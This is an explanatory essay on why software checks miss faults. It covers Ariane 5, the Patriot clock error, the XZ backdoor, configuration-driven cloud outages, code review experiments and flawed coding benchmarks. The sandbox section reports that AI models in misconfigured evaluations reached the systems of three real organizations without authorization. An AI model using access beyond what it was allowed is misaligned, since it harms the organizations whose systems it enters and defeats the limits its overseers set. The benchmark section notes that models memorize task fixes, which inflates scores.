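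The unit also passed rigorous tests, but none of them reproduced Ariane 5's trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight used software models in place of the two real units. The project had originally planned to include the real units but dropped that plan in 1992, partly because it considered them already fully qualified. The Board concluded that including them could have revealed the failure.

Someone reading the code could have noticed the unprotected conversion, especially next to similar ones that had protection. But they could not have told from the code alone that the conversion would fail, because that depended on the rocket's trajectory. The Board also found no direct reference in the code to the reason for leaving the variable unprotected. A sound checker like Astrée would also have needed to be given the rocket's range of velocities. It could have approved the conversion for Ariane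 4's range but would have had to raise an alarm for Ariane 5's.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A battery of Patriot missiles was supposed to protect the area but never engaged the Scud. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) that the battery had been running for over 100 hours, and that an error in its calculation of time had grown so large that the system looked for the Scud in the wrong place.

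The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second. Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that it converted the count to seconds by multiplying by 0.1, which has infinitely many digits in binary, as 1/3 does in decimal. The computer kept only 24 bits, so its value for 0.1 was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Over 100 hours, the error adds up to 0.3433 seconds.

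This does not fully explain the failure, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If the pulses arrive at times t₁ and t₂, and both times are too small by the same fraction ε, the calculated gap is (1 − ε)(t₂ − t₁), which is almost exactly right. According to Skeel, programmers who adapted the software for fast missiles added a more accurate conversion, but not everywhere it was needed. When only the second time was accurate, the calculated gap became:

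t₂ − (1 − ε)t₁ = (t₂ − t₁) + εt₁

The extra term, εt₁, grows with the time since the computer started. GAO calculated that the error shifted the search area by 7 meters after one hour, 137 meters after 20 hours (enough to lose track of a Scud), and 687 meters after 100 hours.

The Patriot's designers expected it to defend against aircraft in Europe and to run for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, batteries stayed in fixed positions and ran for much longer. On 11 February, the Army received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the search area after eight hours. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy and corrected the software, but they assumed that other users didn't run the system for that long. They also didn't calculate when it would fail. The shift grows in proportion to time, and the system loses a Scud once the shift reaches 50%, which takes about 20 hours.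 On 21 February, officials warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

In this case a careful reader of the code could have found the fault. If Skeel is right, the code contained both the shortened value of 0.1 and the inconsistent conversions, and the reader could have calculated how much error each hour added. But the code did not indicate how long crews would leave the system on, so the reader could not have known from it that the error would matter. A correct clock might not have saved the soldiers, because, as Skeel notes, there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

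### When the program that runs is not the one people read

The argument that code is easy to check also assumes that people check the same code that will run, but they usually read the source code, not the machine code. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed that a tampered compiler can insert a hidden flaw into another program even if the source code of both the compiler and the program is clean. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code. The same problem arises with any program that handles other programs, and Thompson expected such flaws to be harder to detect the closer they are to the hardware.

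Most proofs already assume that the compiler is correct, but Thompson's argument concerns deliberate faults in the compiler rather than accidental ones. Random testing with Csmith would probably miss a deliberate fault that affected only one important program.

In 2024, an attack exploited a difference between the public source code of XZ Utils and the software distributed to users. XZ Utils is compression software that many versions of Linux rely on. Malka (2025) writes in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that a maintainer using the name Jia Tan spent three years covertly adding a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to run commands on affected machines. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that one part of the backdoor existed only in the release packages, so anyone who read just the project's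 public repository would have missed it.

The packages carried valid digital signatures, which identify who made a package but don't establish that its contents are safe. Larhzu (2024), the project's other maintainer, confirmed that Jia Tan had created and signed the affected packages. Freund discovered the backdoor because he noticed that, on running machines, remote logins were using too much processor time and a debugging tool was reporting errors.

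### Processors that silently give wrong answers

Even if the right machine code reaches the processor, the processor may compute the wrong result without crashing or reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 1 in 1,000 chips in Google's data centers silently corrupt data because of manufacturing defects that the makers' tests missed. The researchers consider this a lower bound. At that rate, a calculation spread over 1,000 randomly chosen chips has about a 63% chance of using at least one faulty chip.

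Testing a program on a faulty chip may not reveal the fault. In Google's tests of processors already known to be faulty, the median rate was about one wrong output per 1,200 hours of checking, so a program could easily pass an hour of tests on such a chip. The same program may also give a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, because the fault can depend on the chip's temperature, voltage and internal state. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) reports that small changes to a program can make it much more or less reliable on a given chip.

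These faults are hard to find even when people look for them. For one widely used type of server, a few days of testing before the machines went into service caught only 12% of the defective ones. Google also sent some especially interesting faulty chips back to their makers, who could not reproduce the wrong behavior in 36% of them.

Checking the result is sometimes easier than checking the hardware. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) mentions checksums for operations on matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, A and B, in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A program can check the result by adding up each column of A and multiplying the resulting row of totals by B, which takes only a million multiplications. The answer should match the column totals of the product. A single wrong entry changes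 one of those totals, but two errors in the same column could cancel out. The check also has to tolerate small rounding differences.

Most calculations have no such shortcut. Engineers can run them twice on different chips and compare the results, but this doubles the cost.

### Writing down assumptions and monitoring them

Engineers can deal with unlisted inputs by listing them. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption the flight software makes about the values it receives, and compare these with the restrictions on the equipment's use. It also recommended including the trajectory in specifications and test requirements. Software can then monitor many of these assumptions while it runs. At Dhahran, an alarm after 20 hours of operation could have been enough to prevent the failure, because restarting the system reset the clock and took only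 60 to 90 seconds.

Detecting a broken assumption only helps if the response is safe. Ariane 5's units detected the conversion error, but then they shut down. The specification required this because it was written with random hardware failures in mind. A backup unit can handle those, but not a design error that it shares. The Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates instead. That makes sense for a rocket in flight, but a payment program whose figures may be wrong should probably stop.

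Monitoring also takes resources and can disrupt the system being monitored. Ariane's engineers left some conversions unprotected partly to stay within the computer's workload limit. According to GAO, US commanders in the Gulf had portable recorders that could have collected data on the Patriot's performance, but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli data from such recorders revealed the drift. Monitoring can also check only the assumptions that someone has identified.

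### Reproducible builds

A build turns source code into a program ready to run. It is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source gets the same program, bit for bit. If an independent rebuild gives a different result, the source, the tools or the distributed program must differ.

In *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025), Malka argues that comparing builds could have exposed the XZ backdoor. The abstract proposes rebuilding suspect packages from an independent copy of the source and checking that the results match. This comparison is easy to automate, and nobody has to understand the code. But builds often include details such as the date or the order of files on a disk, so developers have to remove these differences before a mismatch is strong evidence of tampering.

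A match shows only that the program came from that source. If the backdoor is in the source, every honest rebuild reproduces it. Rebuilding also doesn't detect the attack Thompson described if everyone uses the same tampered compiler, because they all get the same tampered program. David A. Wheeler developed a countermeasure that uses a second compiler to rebuild the first one from source and compares the result with the original. It works unless both compilers contain matching flaws, which is much harder for an attacker to arrange.

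### Sandboxes and copies of the live system

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, such as other programs' files or the internet. It can prevent harm even when nobody can predict what a program will do or prove that it is harmless. But the isolation depends on software and settings that can also be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports that misconfigured evaluations, which were supposed to be simulations, let the company's AI models gain unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations.

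A sandbox also can't show everything a program will do once it is connected to real systems. The shop can safely run its clean-up program on a practice copy, but that won't show whether another system still needs the orders the program deletes. Testers therefore often build a fuller copy of the live system, with similar machines, data and traffic.

The Inquiry Board recommended similar testing for Ariane 5, with as much real equipment as possible. But engineers can't reproduce a rocket's large accelerations on a test bench, so they have to feed in some sensor signals artificially. They had left the real units out of the original simulations partly because these signals would not be precise enough. The Board accepted that the difficulty was real but thought it better to lose some precision than to leave out the units.

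Other differences are harder to remove. A copy runs on different chips, so testing it won't reveal a defective processor in the live system. The copy must also run long enough to develop faults like the Patriot's. The Army ran an endurance test only after the attack, and the system would have passed an eight-hour test that required only that it still track a Scud. Even a very close copy soon becomes out of date, because people keep changing live services' settings and data.

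## Outages caused by configuration, data and rollout

Suppose the shop's programmer moves the discount from the program into a settings file, which gives a threshold of 10,000 cents and a rate of 10%. The owner can now change the offer without a programmer. He means to raise the rate to 15% but types 150. The code is unchanged and still passes every test the programmer wrote with the old settings, but it now calculates a negative price for every large order.

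A program's configuration is the settings and data that change what it does without changing its code. If the discount program reads its threshold and rate from a settings file, it is in effect a family of programs, one for each combination of the two. In the extreme case, the data is itself a program. An interpreter carries out instructions it reads from a file, so changing the file means writing new code.

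Companies often check configuration changes very differently from code changes. New code usually goes through review and automated tests and then reaches machines gradually over hours or days, while a configuration change may reach all of a company's machines worldwide within seconds. Engineers often need that speed to block a new attack or switch off a broken feature. Programs also generate much of the configuration data, so nobody reads it before it goes out.

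### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs inside the Windows kernel, where a fault can crash the whole computer. In 2024 the company released new versions of the software in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent "rapid response content", files that describe suspicious behavior to look for, to all customers at once. On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

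According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, a content file could set conditions on 21 fields, but the software gave the interpreter values for only 20. Earlier files accepted any value in the 21st field, so the interpreter never needed to read it. The new file set a condition on that field, and the interpreter read past the end of its list of values, which caused the crash.

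CrowdStrike checked the file before releasing it, but the program it used, the Content Validator, was also written for 21 values. The company's earlier tests had used files that accepted anything in the last field, so they didn't reveal the mismatch either.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but a computer that crashes every time it starts can't reliably download a replacement, so people had to start many of the crashing computers in a special mode and delete the file by hand.

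### Google Cloud's blank fields

Google's cloud outage of 12 June 2025 came from faulty code that never ran during its staged rollout. According to Google's incident report, engineers added a new check on 29 May to Service Control, the program that decides whether to allow each request to Google's cloud services. The region-by-region release caused no trouble because the code ran only when a certain kind of policy existed, and nobody had created one yet. The code couldn't handle missing values, and Google had not put it behind a feature flag, a setting that lets engineers turn on new code gradually.

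On 12 June a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database. Google copies this data around the world within seconds, so Service Control crashed in every region. Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and finished turning off the failing code after about 40. In one large region, so many copies of Service Control then restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

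### Three outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes an outage that began with a change to database permissions. The change was meant to let users see details of some underlying tables they could already access. Every five minutes, a program queried the database for a list of columns without specifying which set of tables to use. Before the change, the query returned each column once. Afterward, it also returned the columns of the underlying tables, and the program copied the duplicates into a file of "features", the traits that a machine-learning model uses to detect bots.

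Cloudflare's traffic software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. Prince writes that the number of rows more than doubled and that the bad file had over 200 features, though he doesn't give the exact number. Doubling alone would not have reached the limit. When the software found too many features, it produced an error that the programmers had not handled and crashed.

The first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC, 23 minutes after the permissions change. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so each run could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to go down as well. They restored a good file at 14:30, and all services were working again by 17:06.

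Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. As a result, sites that blocked likely bots also turned away many real visitors.

The next outage came 17 days later. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers were raising a memory limit to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. While making this change gradually, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch, which reaches every server within seconds.

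Nobody had used the kill switch on this type of rule before. The code correctly skipped the rule but then tried to read the results the rule would have produced, a mistake that had been in the code for many years. For about 25 minutes, Cloudflare returned errors for sites that used both the older traffic software and a standard set of rules. These sites accounted for about 28% of its web traffic.

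Cloudflare notes that strong type systems prevent this kind of mistake, and that its newer software, written in Rust, didn't have it. But the newer software was the version that crashed in November. Rust makes programmers account for operations that may fail, but lets them do so by crashing the program.

The third outage came from Cloudflare's effort to prevent outages. Some customers ask Cloudflare to announce their blocks of internet addresses to other networks, so that traffic can reach them. Staff used to remove these blocks by hand when customers asked. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that engineers wrote an automatic task to make removal safer. The task was supposed to request only the blocks marked `pending_delete`, but it left the value of that setting empty. The server ignored the empty setting and returned every block, and the task began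 to delete them all.

The task withdrew the blocks gradually, so an engineer was able to shut it down after it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306. Tests had covered a customer removing a block, but not a task that acted without a customer's request, and the sample data in the test environment was not realistic enough to expose the fault.

Shutting down the task didn't bring the blocks back. Engineers restored about 800 of them around 20:20 UTC, an hour and a half after the withdrawals stopped. The servers had also lost related settings for the other 300 or so, and engineers finished restoring those by hand at 23:03.

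### Knight Capital's eighth server

A rollout can also cause harm if it reaches only some of the machines. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 Securities and Exchange Commission order, a technician had copied new trading code to seven servers but missed the eighth.

The new code reused a flag that had turned on an old trading function, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. So the flag started the new code on seven servers and the old function on the eighth. In 2005 Knight had also moved the code that counted completed shares, so the old function could no longer detect when an order was filled and kept sending orders to the market.

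Testing the new code on its own could not have revealed this problem, because it came from an unintended mix of versions. During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, and those servers began running the old function too.

### Overload that retries keep going

In August 2026 GitHub, where programmers store and share code, was disrupted for nearly eight hours. ITPro's *GitHub outage blamed on misconfigured policy as firm pledges resilience improvements* quotes the company's explanation. An automatic policy was supposed to start more copies of a service when it became busy, but the policy didn't monitor the limits of a helper program attached to the service. When traffic reached a new peak, the helper program ran out of capacity and the policy didn't add more. Delays spread to the machines that distribute traffic, and other programs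 made the problem worse by repeating their failed requests.

Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second, in order of arrival, and normally gets 80. A program that gets no answer within a second tries again, up to three more times. If a brief fault leaves a few hundred requests waiting, each answer takes more than a second and arrives after the program has stopped waiting for it. Every request is then sent four times, which makes 320 a second, and the service spends all its time on answers that arrive too late to be used. The overload continues after the original fault is gone, and ends only if something cuts incoming requests to below 100 a second for long enough to clear the queue.

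GitHub's engineers moved some traffic to a data center in Northern Virginia, but a fault in how programs retried requests soon flooded that one too. Requests to the service that issues access tokens for Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, rose from 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000. The service recovered after engineers reduced the retries and blocked the responses that triggered them.

Programmers can reduce this risk by limiting the number of retries and making each wait longer than the last. They usually add a random delay so that programs that failed together don't all retry at once. Google acknowledged that Service Control lacked such delays when its copies restarted in June 2025.

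### November 2026

Nine outages made the news between 12 and 17 November 2026. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, found no reports that a cyberattack caused any of them. A patch slowed the National Security Agency's internal network, an internal update disrupted Apple's services, and services at a backup site for the payroll company Workday unexpectedly wrote to the live databases. Hochstein could find no details of what had failed in the outages at Anthropic, United Airlines and Marriott.

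Microsoft 365, which includes email and office software, was disrupted for almost 24 hours. Microsoft (2026) blames a defect in Windows that affected only the configuration on certain gateway servers, which handle traffic for its email service, Exchange Online. The defect came from a fix Microsoft wrote for those servers and began releasing in July (iTnews, *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*). Under some loads, too many tasks waited for the same resource and the server stopped responding.

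Microsoft released the fix gradually over several weeks, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. In a statement to customers quoted in ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026), the company said load tests had missed the defect because of the traffic and machines used in its labs. The labs mostly had less powerful machines, and the defect was more likely to appear on newer ones with more processor cores.

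Three conditions coincided on 12 November. About 15 hours earlier, an automatic system had moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, onto the same gateway. About 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, leaving each remaining server with about 16% more work. It was also the busiest time of day in North America. Microsoft first attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, but its final report attributes it to planned maintenance.

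As servers failed, the system sent their traffic to the others, which then failed too. More than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive within two hours, although El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives that figure for North America. When engineers restarted servers, waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed them. The impact ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), and Microsoft declared the incident resolved 12 hours later.

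On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped takeoffs across the United States for more than four hours. A contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a new network device in El Dorado, Arkansas. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the network then received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which made older equipment unstable and disrupted radio and radar at 17 of 22 regional control centers.

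The parties disagree about the cause. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that the preliminary analysis pointed to improper configuration and a bad installation. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, he said the technician had forced the installation through without knowing that the fiber line was faulty. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. The device's maker, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, says it worked as L3Harris had configured it. Its chief executive adds, in AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*, that someone had turned on a feature the device didn't need. These accounts can be partly reconciled, since the unneeded feature could have exposed an incompatibility that did no harm elsewhere.

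### Whether the code was at fault

Outages like these result from a fault in the code combined with data that triggers it. People often describe them as configuration problems, as though the code had been fine, but in most of these cases the same data would have caused no outage, or a much smaller one, in a program without the fault. There would also have been no outage that day if the data had not arrived.

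| Outage | What set it off | Fault already in the software | Age of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | A reused flag on a server with old code | An old function that couldn't tell when an order was filled | 7 years |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A condition on the 21st field | Only 20 values supplied | About 5 months |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | A policy with blank fields | No handling of missing values | 2 weeks |
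| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A file with over 200 features | A crash when the file exceeds the limit | Not stated |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | A kill switch on a new type of rule | An attempt to read results that didn't exist | Many years |
| Microsoft 365, 2026 | Heavier traffic on fewer servers | Tasks blocking one another under load | Over 3 months |

The Ariane 5 failure followed the same pattern, in that an old number conversion failed on a new trajectory. Like the binary-search fault, these faults did no noticeable harm until the program ran with new data or under new loads.

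The label fits some cases better. If the shop's owner types 150 for the discount, the program does what its settings specify. One could still blame the programmer for accepting a discount above 100%, but a 100% limit wouldn't catch 51 typed instead of 15. GitHub's scaling policy was also a wrong setting, although faulty retries then made the damage worse. The label doesn't fit Cloudflare's February 2026 outage, because the task that deleted the addresses was new code with a bug.

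A tool that checks configuration before release can itself be faulty. CrowdStrike's validator passed the bad file, and a software defect let a faulty configuration through in Microsoft's Azure outage of October 2025, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*.

### How often changes cause incidents

Google's reliability engineers wrote in their 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* that roughly 70% of outages are due to changes in a live system. A 2018 companion volume analyzes Google's incident reviews from 2010 to 2017 and separates each outage's trigger from its root cause. New software versions triggered 37% of the outages, and configuration changes triggered 31%. Faulty software was the most common root cause, at 41%, while configuration was not a separate category in the top five. People can therefore cite the same reviews as evidence that configuration causes outages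 or that software does.

Other studies use different definitions, so their percentages are hard to compare:

- Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003), in *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, studied failures at three large internet services. Operator error was the largest cause at two of them, and configuration mistakes were the largest category of operator error.
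- Yin and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems*, examined 546 configuration errors, 309 of them from customers of a commercial storage system. Between 38% and 54% of the mistakes in individual settings, depending on the system, broke an explicit rule about format or permitted values.
- Gunawi and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, collected news reports and public reviews of 597 outages at 32 services between 2009 and 2015. Upgrades accounted for about 16% of the causes they could identify and configuration for about 10%, but for more than half of the outages the public record gave no cause.

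Yin and colleagues chose only cases they already knew were configuration errors, so their sample can't be used to estimate what share of all failures such errors cause. It is more useful for estimating what a checker could catch. Automatically checking formats and ranges would find roughly half of the mistakes in settings, or somewhat fewer. The rest are legal but wrong values, like a discount of 51%.

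Recent counts are less rigorous. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a private tracker that recorded 18 major outages at four cloud companies between January and 10 November 2026. Power or cooling problems caused two of the three outages it lists for Microsoft Azure, and a software bug or automation failure caused the third.

None of these figures gives the risk of a single change, because none includes the number of changes that went well. Large services change constantly, so most outages could follow a change even if only one change in many thousands did any harm.

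### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

After the outages of November and December 2025, Cloudflare began a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which it completed in 2026. The main measure is staged rollout, which means releasing a change to a small share of machines first and to more only while those machines keep working properly. Cloudflare already released software this way, and it says a new system, Snapstone, does the same for configuration. Snapstone packages a data file or a setting, monitors the machines that receive it, and automatically restores the previous version if they start to fail.

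The company also changed its programs so that when they receive data they can't use, they keep using the last version that worked. If a program can't do that, it either continues with reduced functions or stops, whichever the engineers consider less harmful for that service. With this change, the traffic software would have kept using the previous file when it received the oversized one in November 2025.

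Cloudflare has begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Changes go first to customers on the free plan, who in effect test them for paying customers. The company estimates that a faulty change to one such service would now affect only a small percentage of free customers before the system reversed it.

A staged rollout limits how many people a wrong change can harm, and for how long, without requiring anyone to establish beforehand that the change is correct. If engineers release a change to 1% of machines and reverse it after five minutes, then even if it breaks every machine that receives it, the damage is a tiny fraction of what Cloudflare's customers experienced in November 2025. Staging the release is often a better use of effort than another week of tests, because live machines have the real data and traffic that test environments lack.

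Cloudflare says that the completed work would have prevented both the November and December outages. This is plausible because both changes caused errors almost as soon as they arrived, but it is the company's own judgment. Cloudflare also says that configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly "in most cases", so some still do.

A small first stage of a rollout can miss a rare fault. If a change breaks one machine in 1,000 and the first stage has 300 machines, there is about a 74% chance that none of them will fail. The monitoring also has to detect the failure. When Cloudflare's older software gave every visitor a bot score of zero, it returned no errors, so a system that counted only errors would have let the rollout continue.

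Releasing a change in stages also takes time, which is a problem when the change defends against an attack. Cloudflare needs to update its bot data every few minutes because attackers change their methods quickly. Several of these outages began with security work. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former security officials and others warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. Hochstein notes that Wall Street executives and the NSA have told Congress that the November outages were related to fixing vulnerabilities, but he finds explicit reporting of this only for the NSA's own incident.

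A staged rollout misses any harm that appears after the last stage. Microsoft released its gateway fix over several weeks, but the defect had no noticeable effect for more than three months. By then the company's usual rollback tools could not quickly remove it. Engineers had to write a new update, and each server needed five steps, including two restarts.

A small rollout stage also doesn't limit the harm if one machine can affect all the others. According to WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress*, technicians had installed the FAA's new devices at least 68 times without problems, but after one installation, messages began that disrupted most of the country's regional centers. Even if every site were alike, 68 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 4%, by the 3/n rule.

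Rolling back a faulty change also does not always repair the damage. Cloudflare stopped its deletion task and still needed more than four hours to restore every address block, and CrowdStrike could withdraw its file but not restart its customers' computers. Knight Capital could not undo most of its trades, which other firms had accepted at the market price.

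## How well people, test suites and AI reviewers judge code in practice

Before a code change begins to roll out, another programmer has usually read it, a test suite has run on it, and increasingly an AI model has reviewed it. Researchers can measure how well these checks work by planting faults in a program and counting how many are found, or by asking experts to judge the same code again.

### Experiments with planted faults

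Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 people, 72 of them software developers, to review a change to a Java program. The change contained two faults. It mishandled an unusual case, and it left out a `break`, the instruction that stops Java from continuing to the next case in a list. Of the 106 people, 52 found the first fault, 50 found the second, 26 found both, and 30 found neither.

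The order of the files also mattered. The researchers randomly chose which of the two faulty files each reviewer saw first and which last. When the file that mishandled the unusual case came first, 61% of reviewers found the fault, compared with 36% when it came last. For the missing `break`, the difference was smaller (52% versus 43%) and could easily be due to chance. Reviewers kept the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Yet nearly three-quarters of them thought that position had not affected whether they found the first fault.

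Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected, because two people who read the files in the same order are likely to be least careful with the same file.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, got a similar result from 29 professional developers and programs of 75 to 528 lines. Reviewers working without AI found a median of half the planted faults and took 42 minutes on average. Most of these faults made the program harder to maintain rather than wrong, as do most of the defects reviewers find in real projects. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites a study in which 75% of the defects found in code review were of this kind. A review with many useful comments may therefore be weak evidence of whether the program is correct.

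Neither experiment reproduces ordinary working conditions. Programmers know their own projects better than these volunteers knew the test programs, but they may also be more rushed, so their success rate could be higher or lower.

### Reviewing AI-written code

Both experiments used programs written by people. In the small TiCoder study, developers without the tool correctly judged fewer than half of the AI-written programs. Most other evidence about AI-written code comes from project records, which show how often people review changes but not how many faults reviewers miss.

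The most detailed records come from a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper's main estimate of the increase due to AI is smaller, about 46%.

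The company's total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. AI reviewers filled the gap:

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
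| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

When reviewers' load doubled, they commented on about the same number of changes each month as before and approved most of the extra changes without comment. A good change may need no comment, so a silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless.

In a sample of 224 organizations with open-source projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed a trace of AI. This gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), which also studies open-source projects, finds that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review.

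Studies also differ on how quickly AI-written pull requests merge. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that AI agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's. He and colleagues found that AI-written ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than the same author's other work from the same month, after adjusting for size. Both results can be right, because people may give agents simpler tasks in open-source projects.

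Reviewers complain about their workload. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of developers' discussions, one reviewer describes feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Some teams refuse to review more than 500 lines at a time.

### What merge and revert rates can show

Despite thinner human review, the usual signs of quality hardly changed at the company He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. The researchers call this essentially flat, although the unmerged share rose by two-thirds. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly.

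A merge shows only that a person or an automatic rule accepted the change, not whether that decision was correct. If reviewers become more lenient, the merge rate can stay high while quality falls.

Reverts are better evidence, because they usually mean that someone found a problem after the merge. But the number of reverts depends on how many faults people notice as well as how many there are. Suppose 2% of merged changes have a serious fault, and developers notice and revert half of those, or 1% of all merged changes. If the faulty share doubles to 4% and developers notice only a quarter, they still revert 1%. Faults that take years to appear, like the one in Java's binary search, would not show up in these figures.

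Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues therefore looked at what developers did in the one or two weeks after merging an AI-written change. The developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This check is rough, because the data don't show whether a fix concerned the same code.

These figures are still good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If a large share of the new changes had broken the company's product, developers would have had to revert many more of them. He and colleagues claim no more than this, and say that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintainability. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. Outsiders can't check the data because they are confidential, and one of the researchers, He, now works at Microsoft, which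 sells AI coding tools.

### Tests that reject correct code

AI companies need to judge far more programs than people could read, so they use tests instead. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a description of a real problem and the project's code from before the fix. The model's patch counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, which check that it solves the problem and breaks nothing else. Three experts reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

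OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, in which at least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them. OpenAI chose tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, so the sample was not random. Still, the flawed tasks number at least 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark even if the other 362 have no flaws. Epoch AI, a research organization, put the share of flawed tasks at only 5% to 10%.

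In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that the description didn't mention. For example, one task's tests failed any patch that lacked a function called `get_annotation`, although a correct solution could give the function another name or leave it out. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

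Choosing tasks that o3 failed is a good way to find tests that reject correct code, but it tends to miss tests that accept wrong code, because a model is likely to pass those. The audit therefore gives little evidence of how often SWE-bench Verified overstates what models can do.

OpenAI found that scores can overstate a model's ability because the model has seen at least some of the material in training. All the leading models it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. A model that has memorized the fix can pass even a test that requires a function name the description doesn't mention.

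OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks as suspect. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

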